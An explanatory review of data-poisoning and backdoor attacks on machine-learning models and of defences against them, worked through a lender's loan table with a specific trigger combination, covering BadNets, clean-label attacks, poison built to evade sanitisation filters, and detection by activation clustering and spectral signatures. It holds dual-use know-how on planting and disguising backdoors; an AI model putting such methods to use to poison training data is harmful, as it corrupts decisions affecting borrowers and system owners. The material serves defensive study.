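# Defences against data poisoning, how they are tested against backdoors, and what works on business tables

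## Poisoning, backdoors and the points where a defender can act

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through the examples it learns from. A training algorithm takes many examples, each labelled with the right answer, and adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as they can. Anyone who can alter some of the examples can therefore alter the model without touching its code. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, traces the earliest attacks to computer-security research from 2006.

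Backdoors, which date from 2017, have drawn more defensive work than any other form of data poisoning. A backdoored model behaves normally unless an input contains a hidden pattern, called the trigger, which makes the model give the output the attacker chose. Defences exist for every stage from data collection to daily use of the model. Which ones a defender can use depends on whether they have access to the data, the training run, the finished model, or only the model's answers.

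### Three aims, and one table of loans

For example, a lender might have a table of 100,000 past loans, one per row. The columns hold what the lender knew on the day it paid out the loan (the borrower's income, debts and missed payments, and the loan's amount, term and purpose), and a last column holds the label, "repaid" or "defaulted". The lender trains a model on the table to judge new applications.

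An attacker who wants to hurt the lender can make the model worse at everything by swapping labels. If many good loans are marked as defaulted and many bad ones as repaid, predictions get worse for all applicants. Random swaps can fall far short of the most damaging choice, but finding that choice is computationally intractable, so attackers approximate it (Cinà and colleagues). An older attack with the same aim worked on SpamBayes, an email filter. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes how it padded spam messages with words from legitimate mail, so that the retrained filter gave legitimate mail a high spam score. The victim can see the damage from such attacks. Accuracy drops on loans that the lender held back from training, and a careful lender will not use the model. It is also unclear how well these attacks work against large neural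 networks, since those that succeeded altered a large share of the training set.

Another attacker may want a single application approved, such as that of a cousin with a poor record. This attacker adds invented borrowers to the table, with values close to the cousin's and the label "repaid". If the attack works, the model approves the cousin and treats nearly everybody else as before, so overall accuracy hardly changes. Nobody has to alter the application when it comes in, but the attacker must know beforehand what it will contain. Cinà and colleagues object that some well-known attacks of this type were designed and scored on the same test images, so the results don't show whether the attacks would still work if the target changed slightly.

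Any applicant who knows the trigger can use a backdoor. A backdoor requires more access than a training-only attack, because the attacker must alter the training data and later add the trigger to the input when the model is used. Goldblum and colleagues use this difference as their main way of classifying attacks. Other surveys, including *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), classify attacks by the harm they do. An availability attack makes the model less useful to everyone, while an integrity attack plants a specific misbehaviour and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour intact. Cinà and colleagues count both backdoors and attacks on one chosen case as integrity attacks.

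The three aims have a common mathematical form, a problem on two levels. Write D for the clean rows and P for the poisoned ones. Training on both together yields the parameters θ* that have the lowest training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The attacker cannot set θ* directly and can only steer it through the choice of P. To lower accuracy, the attacker looks for the P that maximises L(V, θ*), the loss on a set V of ordinary cases. For the other two aims the attacker minimises

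L(V, θ*) + L(T, θ*)

where the first term keeps ordinary cases right and the second pushes the cases in T towards the attacker's chosen class. In the cousin's case T holds one application. For a backdoor it holds many different cases, all with the trigger added. Solving this with gradients is expensive, because the computing time grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Many backdoor attacks skip the optimisation altogether: the attacker fixes a trigger by hand and leaves it to ordinary training to pick it up.

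To poison the lender's table this way, the attacker selects 1,000 loans that ended in default. The attacker sets each loan's amount to $7,350, its term to 42 months and its purpose to "home repairs", and changes its label to "repaid". Many borrowers have one of these values, but very few have all three, and no other row in the table does.

Judged by income and missed payments, the 1,000 rows look like defaults, so a model that relies on those columns gets most of them wrong. One extra rule, which predicts "repaid" for this combination of amount, term and purpose, classifies them all correctly. It causes no errors elsewhere because no legitimate row has the combination. Training reduces errors, and this single rule removes about a thousand of them. If an applicant with heavy debts and a string of missed payments asks for $5,000 over 36 months, the model predicts a default and the lender refuses.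 If the same person then asks for $7,350 over 42 months for home repairs, which matches the rule, the model predicts "repaid" and the lender makes the loan.

### Measuring the attack and the detector

The combination of three values is the trigger, and "repaid" is the target class, the output the attacker wants. The poison rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered or added, here 1,000 in 100,000, or 1%.

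To see what the attack achieved, the lender needs loans that the attacker has not altered and that were not used in training. Suppose it has 20,000 such loans, of which 17,000 were repaid and 3,000 defaulted (all these figures are invented). A model trained on the unpoisoned table classifies 16,400 of the good loans and 1,800 of the bad ones correctly. That is 18,200 in all, which gives a clean accuracy (accuracy on inputs without a trigger) of 91%. The poisoned model classifies 18,180 correctly, or 90.9%, a difference too small to notice.

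The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class, counting only inputs whose true class is different. To measure it, the tester writes the trigger into each of the 3,000 defaulted loans and runs the poisoned model on them. If the model labels 2,850 of them "repaid", the rate is 95%.

Both halves of that definition matter more for a lender than for someone who sorts photographs into a hundred classes. The honest model also mistakes 1,200 of the 3,000 defaulters for good borrowers, so if the combination makes no difference to it, it scores 40% without a backdoor. The backdoor accounts for the 55 points above that. Leaving out the loans that were good to begin with matters too. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a study of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, defines the rate as backdoor activations over all triggered inputs, without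 that exclusion. If all 20,000 loans carry the trigger and every "repaid" counts as an activation, the honest model scores 88%.

Two further numbers describe a detector, a program that flags suspicious rows. Its true positive rate is the share of poisoned rows it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean rows it flags by mistake. Suppose a detector flags 900 of the 1,000 poisoned rows in the lender's table and 1,980 of the 99,000 clean ones. Its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 2%, but fewer than a third of the 2,880 flagged rows are poisoned, because clean rows outnumber poisoned ones 99 to 1. If the lender deletes every flagged row, it loses 1,980 clean rows and still trains on 100 poisoned ones.

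### BadNets

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack on which nearly every later defence is first tested. The paper addresses the risk of outsourcing. Training a neural network took weeks on expensive hardware, so users sent the job to a cloud provider or started from a model that somebody else had trained. In the paper's scenario, the user specifies the network's architecture, supplies the training data, and accepts the result only if its accuracy on a private validation set reaches a threshold. The trainer may do anything in between but must return a network with the specified architecture. This rules out adding a separate trigger detector, so the same weights must both perform the user's task and detect the trigger.

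The attacker picks a random fraction of the training images, adds copies of them that bear the trigger, and labels the copies to suit the attack. The network then trains on the enlarged set in the usual way, though in some runs Gu and colleagues had to adjust settings such as the step size to get the training error to fall.

They first tested the attack on handwritten digits, using a standard network that was 99.5% accurate. The trigger was one bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. They ran all 90 versions in which the network is trained to mislabel one digit as another. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some versions it fell. On triggered images, the network failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. In a harder version, the network had to label every triggered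 digit as the next one up, and it did so for more than 99% of them. It was enough for poisoned images to make up 10% of the training set, but that is ten times the lender's poison rate.

The better-known experiment used 8,612 pictures of American traffic signs, classed as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The attack was meant to make the networks classify stop signs with the sticker as speed limits, and it succeeded for between 90% and 94% of them, depending on the sticker. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

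Average accuracy on clean signs stayed between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for the honest network, and the paper concludes that the backdoored networks would pass validation. The averages support that conclusion, but the class-by-class results make the attack easier to notice. Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9% with the yellow square and to 76.3% with the bomb. A user who checked each class separately might have become suspicious, though accuracy alone would not have identified a backdoor as the cause.

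Gu and colleagues found that some groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of the traffic-sign networks became active only when the sticker was present. Much of the later work on detection starts from that observation. When a user downloads the backdoored American network and retrains its final layers for Swedish signs, the resulting model is 74.9% accurate on clean signs, slightly better than one built from a network without the backdoor, and 61.6% accurate when the sticker appears. To strengthen the attack, Gu and colleagues amplified the neurons that respond to the sticker twentyfold, which lowered accuracy to 45.1% with the sticker and 68.3% on clean signs. The backdoor survived because the user did not retrain the earlier layers. Goldblum and colleagues report that basic backdoors of this type almost disappear when a user retrains the whole network on clean data.

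The lender's attacker has much less power than a dishonest cloud provider and can only write rows, but that is enough to plant a backdoor. Goldblum and colleagues report that, in the same year as BadNets, Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker can do this without access to the training run and with far fewer poisoned examples.

### Wrong labels and right ones

BadNets is a dirty-label attack, in which the poisoned examples carry false labels. The attack on the lender is another, since it changes the labels of 1,000 defaults to "repaid". A clean-label attack leaves every label correct, so it can still work when experts or a trusted automatic procedure assign the labels, or when someone looks through the data before training.

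Anyone can see that a picture of a stop sign labelled "speed limit" is mislabelled. A false "repaid" label in a loan table is plausible because borrowers with bad records do sometimes repay, and the only way to catch it is to check the payment ledger. A dirty-label attack on a table can therefore be about as inconspicuous as a clean-label attack on images, provided nobody checks the table against its source.

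Clean labels make the attacker's work harder. Suppose the attacker writes the trigger into 1,000 loans whose borrowers did repay. Most of them had good incomes and tidy records, so the model already predicts "repaid" from those columns, and learning the trigger would remove few errors. Image attackers faced the same problem. Goldblum and colleagues credit Turner and colleagues with one solution, which is to distort pictures of the target class until they are hard to recognise and then add the trigger, so that the trigger becomes the easiest thing to learn. Another is to slightly alter ordinary pictures of the target class until the network represents them internally much as it does triggered pictures. The trigger then does not appear in the training set. Such attacks work best when the attacker can experiment on a model much like the victim's. For the lender's table, the equivalent would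 be to add the trigger to the records of borrowers who looked like bad risks but repaid.

The distinction also affects how far published results carry over, since most defence papers test only against dirty labels.

### How the poison gets in

Goldblum and colleagues point out that dataset builders accept data from outsiders, which computer security normally advises against. An attacker can leave corrupted material on the web for an automated collector to pick up, or send samples straight to a system that learns from its users, such as a chatbot, a spam filter or a database of user profiles. The standard example of the second method is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was meant to learn from conversation and learned to make offensive statements.

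The first route for an attack on the lender is shared data. A lender with too few loans may buy a table from a broker or pool records with other firms. Whoever supplies those rows controls both the columns and the labels, and so can mount the full dirty-label attack.

Customers can also poison the data, but they control less of it. Applicants fill in their own forms and choose their own amount, term and purpose, but they can get a loan recorded as repaid only by repaying it. A ring of borrowers who all took out the same unusual loan and paid it back would poison the table with correct labels, at the cost of the interest. Their reach is limited because the lender records outcomes only for loans it grants, and it tends to refuse the borrowers most useful to the attacker.

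Outsourced training gives the attacker the most control. The contractor can add rows, change the training algorithm's settings, or set the model's parameters by hand, and the lender never sees the data the contractor actually used. A model downloaded from a stranger carries a similar risk. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security report (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), treats poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) as current supply-chain threats to coding agents, with consequences that include running an attacker's code on the victim's machine.

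Cinà and colleagues argue that researchers learn little about real systems from attacks that need almost the whole training set, and should give more weight to attackers who control a small fraction of it. The lender's 1% is realistic by that standard.

### How surveys sort the defences

*Machine Learning Security* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), an early survey, divides the security problems of machine learning into five classes: poisoning of the training set, backdoors in the training set, adversarial examples (inputs that an attacker alters to fool a finished model that has not been tampered with), theft of the model, and recovery of sensitive training data. It also suggests how to evaluate a system's security. It separates poisoning from backdoors, whereas later surveys mostly treat a backdoor as one kind of poisoning. The later usage fits the lender's case better, because an attacker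 could pursue any of the three aims with the same access to the same table.

Goldblum and colleagues sort defences by what they do. Some detect poison, either in the data or in the finished model. Some repair a model that has already learned the backdoor. The rest change the training so that the poison never takes effect. A defender's options also depend on what they can access. Someone who outsourced the whole training process and cannot see the data cannot use methods that look for poisoned examples, and several repair methods need a supply of clean examples.

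Cinà and colleagues divide defences more finely, into six strategies. A defender can clean the training data, train robustly, inspect a model for signs of compromise, clean the model, reconstruct the trigger, or clean inputs once the model is in use. They also mark which of four things each published defence requires: the training data, a separate clean validation set, control of the training procedure, and access to the model's parameters. These requirements are more useful than the categories to a reader with a system to protect. Cleaning the training data requires that data and, in a few cases, a clean validation set, but not control of the training procedure. Robust training requires the data, control of the training procedure and access to the parameters, but no clean validation set. For the other four strategies, the requirements vary from method to method, which Cinà and colleagues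 consider an open problem because it makes defences hard to compare.

Another survey, *Backdoor Learning* (2020), divides defences into only two main categories, empirical and certified. Empirical defences have worked in experiments, while certified ones come with a proof, usually that a given prediction cannot change if the attacker altered no more than a stated number of training examples. This division is independent of the others and concerns how far a defender can trust a defence.

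More recent work mostly sorts defences by stage, an idea older than these surveys. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) already separates defences before or during training from those after training, and adds an "in-flight" stage, when the model is in use, for which it reports no known method. Researchers have never agreed on the number of stages. Abad and colleagues use three, *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) uses four, and *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) uses five, including a separate stage for deployment. They also disagree about where some defences belong. *MM-BD* (2022) counts the removal of suspicious examples as a defence during training, while most others place it before training.

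### What the defender must have at each stage

Four stages cover the defences that matter for the lender.

| Stage | What the defender does | What the defender must have |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Finds suspicious examples and removes or relabels them | The training data; for some methods a trusted set, meaning a small set of examples known to be clean |
| During training | Changes the training so that poisoned examples have less effect | The training data and full control of the training run |
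| After training | Tests the finished model for a backdoor, or removes one | The model, for most methods with its parameters, and often a trusted set; no training data |
| In use | Screens or cleans each input as it arrives | The inputs and the model's outputs; for some methods also its internal activations |

Many methods for finding poisoned images search the internal activations of a neural network that someone must first train on the suspect data. For these methods, "before training" in the first row means before training the model that goes into service.

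Even a small trusted set is also hard to obtain. Abad and colleagues call it a standard assumption that the defender has one. A lender whose whole table came from a broker would have to build the set by checking a few hundred loans against payment records. The lender would also have to be sure that the same attacker had not altered those records.

The lender's options depend on how it got its model. If it trains on its own table, it can act at all four stages. If it bought a finished model, it can't act at the first two. If it sends applications to an outside scoring service, it can do little beyond screening the inputs. More of the research covers defences that a buyer could use. Of the 183 defence papers that Abad and colleagues examined, nearly 60% present defences that work after training, 33% during it, and fewer than 5% before it. Abad and colleagues regard the stage after training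 as the worst case for a defender, who has to assume that the attack has already succeeded. They criticise the field for neglecting the earlier stages, where they think defences are more effective.

Defences for different stages start from different assumptions, so comparing them directly means little, but a defender who can act at several stages can use them together, as *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* points out. Unlike defences at earlier stages, screening inputs may identify the person trying to use the backdoor. At the lender, that would be the applicant who asks for $7,350 over 42 months for home repairs.

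## Removing suspicious examples before training

A lender that trains on its own table can search it for suspicious rows and delete them before training. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* still describes this kind of filtering as a first line of defence. The oldest filters use only a row's values, its label, or its effect on accuracy. Most of them give each row a suspicion score and delete the rows above a threshold.

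A stricter detection threshold removes more poisoned rows but also deletes more clean ones. The detector described earlier deletes 1,980 of the lender's clean rows and misses 100 poisoned ones, which leaves a table of 97,120 rows and cuts the poison rate from 1% to about 0.1%. Those 100 rows may still be enough to plant the backdoor, because a model that learns to predict "repaid" whenever the trigger appears avoids up to 100 training errors. If a stricter threshold caught 99% of the poisoned rows but flagged 10% of the clean ones, the lender would delete another 7,920 clean rows to remove another 90 poisoned ones.

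The clean rows that a filter deletes tend to be unusual cases, such as the borrower with a poor record who repaid. The model needs those cases to learn where its usual rules fail. A lender loses clean rows even if nobody attacked it. At a 2% false positive rate, the filter deletes 2,000 rows from an unpoisoned table of 100,000.

### Distance from the centre of a class

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied two filters that measure how far an example lies from the centre of its class. Write x for the example's values as a list of numbers and y for its label, one of two. The centroid μ_y is the average of all examples with label y, and μ_−y is the average of the other class. The sphere filter keeps an example if

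‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y

so it deletes everything outside a radius r_y around the centroid. The slab filter keeps an example if

|⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ_−y⟩| ≤ s_y

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which here measures distance along the line joining the two centroids and ignores every other direction. In the loan table, with all columns on a common scale, that line might run from heavy debts and missed payments to good incomes and clean repayment records. A typical defaulter labelled "repaid" would lie far along this line from the "repaid" centroid. The defender sets r_y and s_y so that the filters delete a chosen share of the data.

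Steinhardt and colleagues also worked out a limit on the damage that any attack could do to overall accuracy. Suppose the attacker adds εn poisoned examples to a set D of n clean ones, and training produces a model θ̂. If the model does not overfit, its loss on new cases is close to L(D, θ̂), its average loss on the clean examples. Loss is never negative, so adding the loss on the poison that passed the filter can only raise the figure. Training minimises exactly this sum, so the sum is no larger for θ̂ than for any other model θ. Finally, no poisoned example can add more loss than the worst point in F, the region that the filter allows. The loss on new cases is therefore at most about

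min over θ of [ L(D, θ) + ε · max over (x, y) in F of ℓ(x, y, θ) ]

where ℓ is the loss on one example. The bound is approximate because it assumes little overfitting, and also that the filter deletes no clean examples that matter much. It requires a convex loss, which rules out neural networks, and the defender needs clean data to compute it. Steinhardt and colleagues offer it as a way to assess a defence at the design stage.

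They applied it to linear classifiers with both filters in place. On handwritten ones and sevens (MNIST-1-7) and on photographs of dogs and fish (Dogfish), no attack they tried pushed the error above 4%, even when the attacker added 30% poison. The bounds were 7% and 10%. On IMDB reviews, which the model sorts into positive and negative, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews have tens of thousands of word counts as features, most of them irrelevant, and the class centres are close together, so many harmful points can pass the filters. The lender's data has far fewer columns, but its two classes also overlap.

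All these results assume a filter that knows the true centroids, but a real defender has to estimate them from data that may contain poison. With 30% poison, the attacker could shift the centroids and rotate the slab, which raised the error on ones and sevens to 40%. The two image datasets remained safe with up to 5% poison. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) fits both filters on a clean starting set that the attacker cannot alter. This helps against shifted centroids, but the bound still covers only average loss on ordinary inputs, which a backdoor does not affect.

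### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) describes an algorithm that corrects suspicious labels instead of deleting rows. For each row, the algorithm finds the k most similar other rows and the most common label among them. If that label's share reaches a threshold η, between 0.5 and 1, the algorithm assigns it to the row. Otherwise the row keeps its own label. The main experiment uses two classes and sets η to 0.5, so the most common label always reaches the threshold and every row takes the majority label of its neighbours.

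The tests of the relabelling method used three datasets with only 100 training examples each: breast-cancer records, the digits one and seven, and a spam table. Flipping the most damaging 20% of the labels multiplied the error by 2.8, 6.0 and 4.5 respectively. Relabelling brought the error back to about the clean level on the cancer and spam data, and close to it on the digits. When there was no attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse. The defender also needed a small trusted set to choose the method's parameter k.

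Paudice and colleagues expect the method to relabel similar shares of honest examples in both classes, so that the mistakes roughly cancel out. That seems unlikely for loans. If the neighbours' vote were as accurate as the lender's honest model, it would turn 40% of genuine defaults into "repaid" and fewer than 4% of repaid loans into "defaulted". The vote may also fail to correct the poisoned labels. The 1,000 poisoned rows share an amount, a term and a purpose, so many of their nearest neighbours may be other poisoned rows, also labelled "repaid". Paudice and colleagues leave coordinated poisoned points to future research.

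*Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* (2025) also corrects labels, but it uses a large language model to detect and replace poisoned labels in wearable-sensor data.

### Reject on negative impact

A third kind of filter tests whether training on an example makes the model less accurate. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed it in 2008 to defend the SpamBayes email filter against the padded-spam attack. In their test, reject on negative impact (RONI), the defender draws 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from the existing mail. The defender trains SpamBayes on the 20 with and without the message under test, counts the change in errors on the 50, and averages over five draws. If the average increase in errors is too large, the defender leaves the message out of training.

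In a small first experiment, RONI rejected every attack message that contained a whole dictionary of words and none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Training on any one of the attack messages reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4, so a simple threshold separated the two groups.

The same test failed against a focused attack, in which the spam contained only words that the attacker expected in one future email, such as a competitor's bid. The attack affects how that email is classified, and it is not among the 50. The test also misses a backdoor, because no validation loan carries the trigger. Training on all 1,000 poisoned rows made the lender's model get 20 more loans wrong out of 20,000, or 0.02 per row. In a small sample, a poisoned row might slightly reduce accuracy because it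 labels a bad borrower "repaid", but so would an honest row for a bad borrower who did repay. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) points out that cleaning methods of this type assume corrupt data affects test performance, which is not necessarily true of poisoned data.

A variant called tRONI measures only the effect on the attacker's target. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) points out that the defender must then know the target. For a backdoor, that would mean knowing the trigger, and a lender that knew the trigger could search the table for it instead.

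RONI is also slow. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) notes that the number of models to train grows in proportion to the training set and that the test needs a sizable clean set. Five draws for each of the lender's 100,000 rows would take about 500,000 small training runs. RONI isn't reliable against attacks on overall accuracy either. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) tried it on poisoned regression models, which predict a number instead of a class, and the models sometimes performed worse than with no defence.

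### Poison designed to pass the filters

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to get past five filters at once. Two were the sphere and slab filters. The third deletes examples that lie far from their fifth-nearest neighbour. The fourth, the loss filter, trains a model on all the data and deletes the examples it fits worst. The fifth finds the main directions in which the data vary and deletes examples that lie far outside them. Each filter worked alone and deleted 5% of each class, more than the 3% the attacker could add.

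| Dataset | Task | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Spam or legitimate email | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB | Positive or negative review | 11.9% | 29.2% |
| Dogfish | Dog or fish | 1.3% | about 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 | Handwritten one or seven | 0.7% | almost unchanged |

The attacks succeed partly because they put the poison in tight groups. Each poisoned point then has close neighbours, so the neighbour filter keeps it. A large enough group also shifts the main directions of the data towards itself. The loss filter fails because a model that fits one point in the group fits them all. Fitting the group therefore reduces the total loss a lot, so training tends to do it, and the poisoned points end up with low loss. Grouping the points limits the attacker very little. Koh and colleagues prove that, for two common types of linear classifier and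 a fixed allowed region, an attacker who can produce a model with many different poisoned points can produce the same model with copies of just two, one per class. Deleting duplicates wouldn't help much, since the attacker can add a little noise to each copy.

The sphere and slab filters withstand grouping because they depend on centroids, which 3% poison barely moves. But because the centroids are so stable, the attacker can work out the allowed region in advance and search it for the most harmful points. In two of the three attacks, Koh and colleagues first pick "decoy" parameters, which define a bad model that still fits the clean training data fairly well. They then search the region for points that would lead ordinary training towards that model, and use only points that the decoy fits well. If the attack works, the poison has low loss under the trained model and passes the loss filter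 too. An older attack without this step reached only 10.0% error on Enron against the loss filter. The fastest of the new attacks took 27 seconds to find poison that raised the Enron error to 17%.

The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test set and the defender's training procedure. When the defender used a different procedure, the loss filter greatly reduced the damage, but the other four filters did not. The sphere filter also mattered because without it the attacker could place points as far away as they liked.

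These attacks aim to raise the overall error, which requires a large change to the model. A backdoor requires a smaller change, and the lender's attacker gets much of the disguise without extra work, because the poisoned rows already form a group in three columns and $7,350, 42 months and "home repairs" are each ordinary values. An attacker worried about the slab filter could pick defaulters with fairly good records, but learning the trigger would then reduce the model's training error by less.

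### Label-error detection

Honest datasets contain wrong labels too, and the usual tool for finding them is Confident Learning. It splits the data into parts, trains a model on all but one, and predicts the labels of the part left out. It flags a label if the model gives it a much lower probability than another class. Its performance varies widely. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), between 92% and 97% of the labels flagged in several image sets were wrong. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared Confident Learning with a manual review of 40,000 scanned pages, which found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of them. Confident Learning estimated the error rate at 2.0% to 6.0%, and with default settings it found less than a quarter of the wrong labels.

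For tables, Ali, Kang and Seneviratne (2026), in *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data*, combined eight detectors, weighted to suit each dataset. On average, the combination did about as well as Confident Learning alone. The test provides little evidence about attacks, because Ali and colleagues introduced errors by flipping the labels that were least likely according to a logistic regression. With two classes, the first labels flipped are often ones that already differed from the regression's predictions, so flipping them makes them match. The lender's attacker does the opposite, giving good labels to borrowers who look like bad risks.

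Even so, label checking would work poorly on the lender's table. Suppose it flags every row whose label differs from the prediction of the lender's clean model. At the error rates given earlier, it flags about 600 poisoned rows, along with 3,000 repaid loans and 5,600 defaults that are correctly labelled. Confident Learning would probably do worse, since it trains on the poisoned table. With the table split into five parts, each model would train on about 800 poisoned rows, learn the trigger, and confirm the false labels on the other 200.

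Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured the harm of checking labels with a model that has already learned from them. They used FLIP, an attack that changes only labels. The attacker trains models on images with the trigger, then works out which labels on the untouched images would steer a new model the same way. Flipping 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, produced a backdoor that worked more than 94% of the time in each of the four class pairs they tried.

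In a test on one of those attacks, which makes the model classify dogs as cats, each image was scored by how many of its nearest neighbours had a different label. When the poisoned model was used to measure similarity, an image with a flipped label scored higher than a correctly labelled one only 55% of the time, barely better than chance. This rose to 97% with features from a public image model that had never seen the labels. The lender's columns don't depend on the labels either, but the attacker supplied the values in some of them.

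Dey and Islam also retrained the model after each filter, and the filter that ranked the flips better did not always protect better. Confident Learning scored 95.9% for its ranking, and a filter based on class centroids scored 95.1%. Yet when each filter deleted the same number of examples, the backdoor still worked on 67.3% of triggered dogs after Confident Learning and 25.7% after the centroid filter. The score averages over the whole ranking, but the defender deletes only the top of it, where Confident Learning had far fewer of the flips. However, when an attacker knew the centroid filter and chose flips to avoid it, that filter found only 1.4% of them, while the cruder neighbour count found 58.5%.

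*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) uses a few examples that an expert has confirmed as poisoned, alongside a few confirmed clean ones, and flags any data that resemble the poisoned examples more than the clean ones. Many filters instead compare the data with a trusted set, and Han and colleagues cite evidence that these defences fail when less than 1% of that set is poisoned. Professional inspectors also missed more than 86% of poisoned images whose labels were correct. On CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test of attacks on a single chosen image, while discarding less than 2% of the data.

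Han and colleagues tested only images, but the lender could get confirmed examples by checking "repaid" labels against its payment ledger. If it found a few false labels on applications that all asked for $7,350 over 42 months for home repairs, it could use that pattern to find the rest.

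## Finding poisoned examples through the model's internal activations

A lender that uses a neural network can examine what the network computes for each loan, as well as the loan's columns and label. Each layer of the network turns its input into a new list of numbers, called activations, and the final layer uses the list it receives to predict a class. The activations at a chosen layer are the example's latent representation. A network trained on the poisoned table predicts "repaid" for a good borrower because of income and past payments, but for a defaulter with the trigger because of amount, term and purpose. The two loans therefore often have quite different representations.

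To use this difference, the defender trains a network on the suspect data and computes the representation of every training example. The defender then looks within each class for a group of examples whose representations lie apart from the rest, deletes those examples, and trains a new network on the remaining data.

The search works much better on activations than on raw data. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) argue in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that training strengthens the trigger's signal because the trigger predicts the label so well. When they searched the raw pixels instead, the signal was too weak to detect.

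### Activation Clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, use the activations of the last hidden layer to split each class in two, and then judge the split. Distances between vectors with very many entries become uninformative, so they first reduce each vector to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for directions in which the data vary independently. Then they run the k-means algorithm with two groups. It places two centres, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

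K-means returns two groups whether or not the class contains poison, so the defender still has to check whether either group is poisoned. Chen and colleagues' most reliable test is to train a new network without one of the groups and then use it to classify that group. The defender counts the examples that the network assigns to their existing label (l) and those it assigns to the most common other class (p). If l/p is below 1, the group is probably poisoned. At the lender, a network trained without the 1,000 triggered rows would classify most of them as defaults. In ten classes from Chen and colleagues' experiments, l/p was at most 0.13 for poisoned groups and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

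Two quicker tests avoid the extra training run. The first compares the sizes of the two groups, because clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while a poisoned class splits roughly into its clean and poisoned parts. The second uses the silhouette score, which measures how much closer examples lie to their own group than to the other. Its scores overlapped, ranging from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean classes and from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned ones.

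Chen and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits, American road signs and film reviews. In the reviews, which have two classes like the loans, they added an odd signature to positive reviews and labelled them negative. The clustering separated nearly all the poison from the clean data in all three tasks. It also did so when they merged the digits seven, eight and nine into one class, which suggests that the method can still work when a class is varied. Clustering the raw digit images instead of the activations sorted only 58.6% of examples correctly.

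However, poison made up at least 10% of the target class in these tests. The lender's table has about 86,000 rows labelled "repaid", of which 1,000 (1.2%) are poisoned. K-means splits rows so as to minimise the squared distances within each group, and separating so few rows reduces those distances very little unless the poisoned rows lie far from the rest.

### Spectral Signatures

Tran and colleagues score each example instead of splitting the class. For a class with n examples, write r_i for the representation of example i and r̄ for the average of all n. The defender subtracts r̄ from every r_i, stacks the results as the rows of a matrix, and computes its top right singular vector v. This is the direction, with length 1, in which the centred representations vary most. The score of example i is

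τ_i = ((r_i − r̄) · v)²

which is the squared distance from the average along that one direction. The defender deletes the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the attacker is assumed to have poisoned. Since the target class is unknown, the defender does this in every class and then retrains from scratch.

Suppose a class has eight examples with two activations each, and two of the eight are poisoned.

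| Representation | After subtracting the average (4, 4) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | (−2, −2) | 8 |
| (3, 3) | (−1, −1) | 2 |
| (4, 1) | (0, −3) | 4.5 |
| (1, 4) | (−3, 0) | 4.5 |
| (5, 1) | (1, −3) | 2 |
| (1, 5) | (−3, 1) | 2 |
| (9, 7), poisoned | (5, 3) | 32 |
| (7, 9), poisoned | (3, 5) | 32 |

The centred points vary most along the diagonal, so v is (1, 1)/√2. For the point (9, 7), the projection is (5 + 3)/√2, or about 5.7, and its square is 32. If the defender assumes two poisoned examples, they delete three points: both poisoned points and the clean point (2, 2).

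The poison dominates v here because it lies far from the clean points. Tran and colleagues prove a condition that guarantees this. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of both the clean and poisoned groups in any direction. If the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, some cut-off on the score misclassifies less than a share ε of each group. To meet this condition, the averages must be about 11σ apart with 5% poison, and about 23σ apart with the lender's 1.2%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the constant 6 is loose, but rarer poison must lie further out to meet it.

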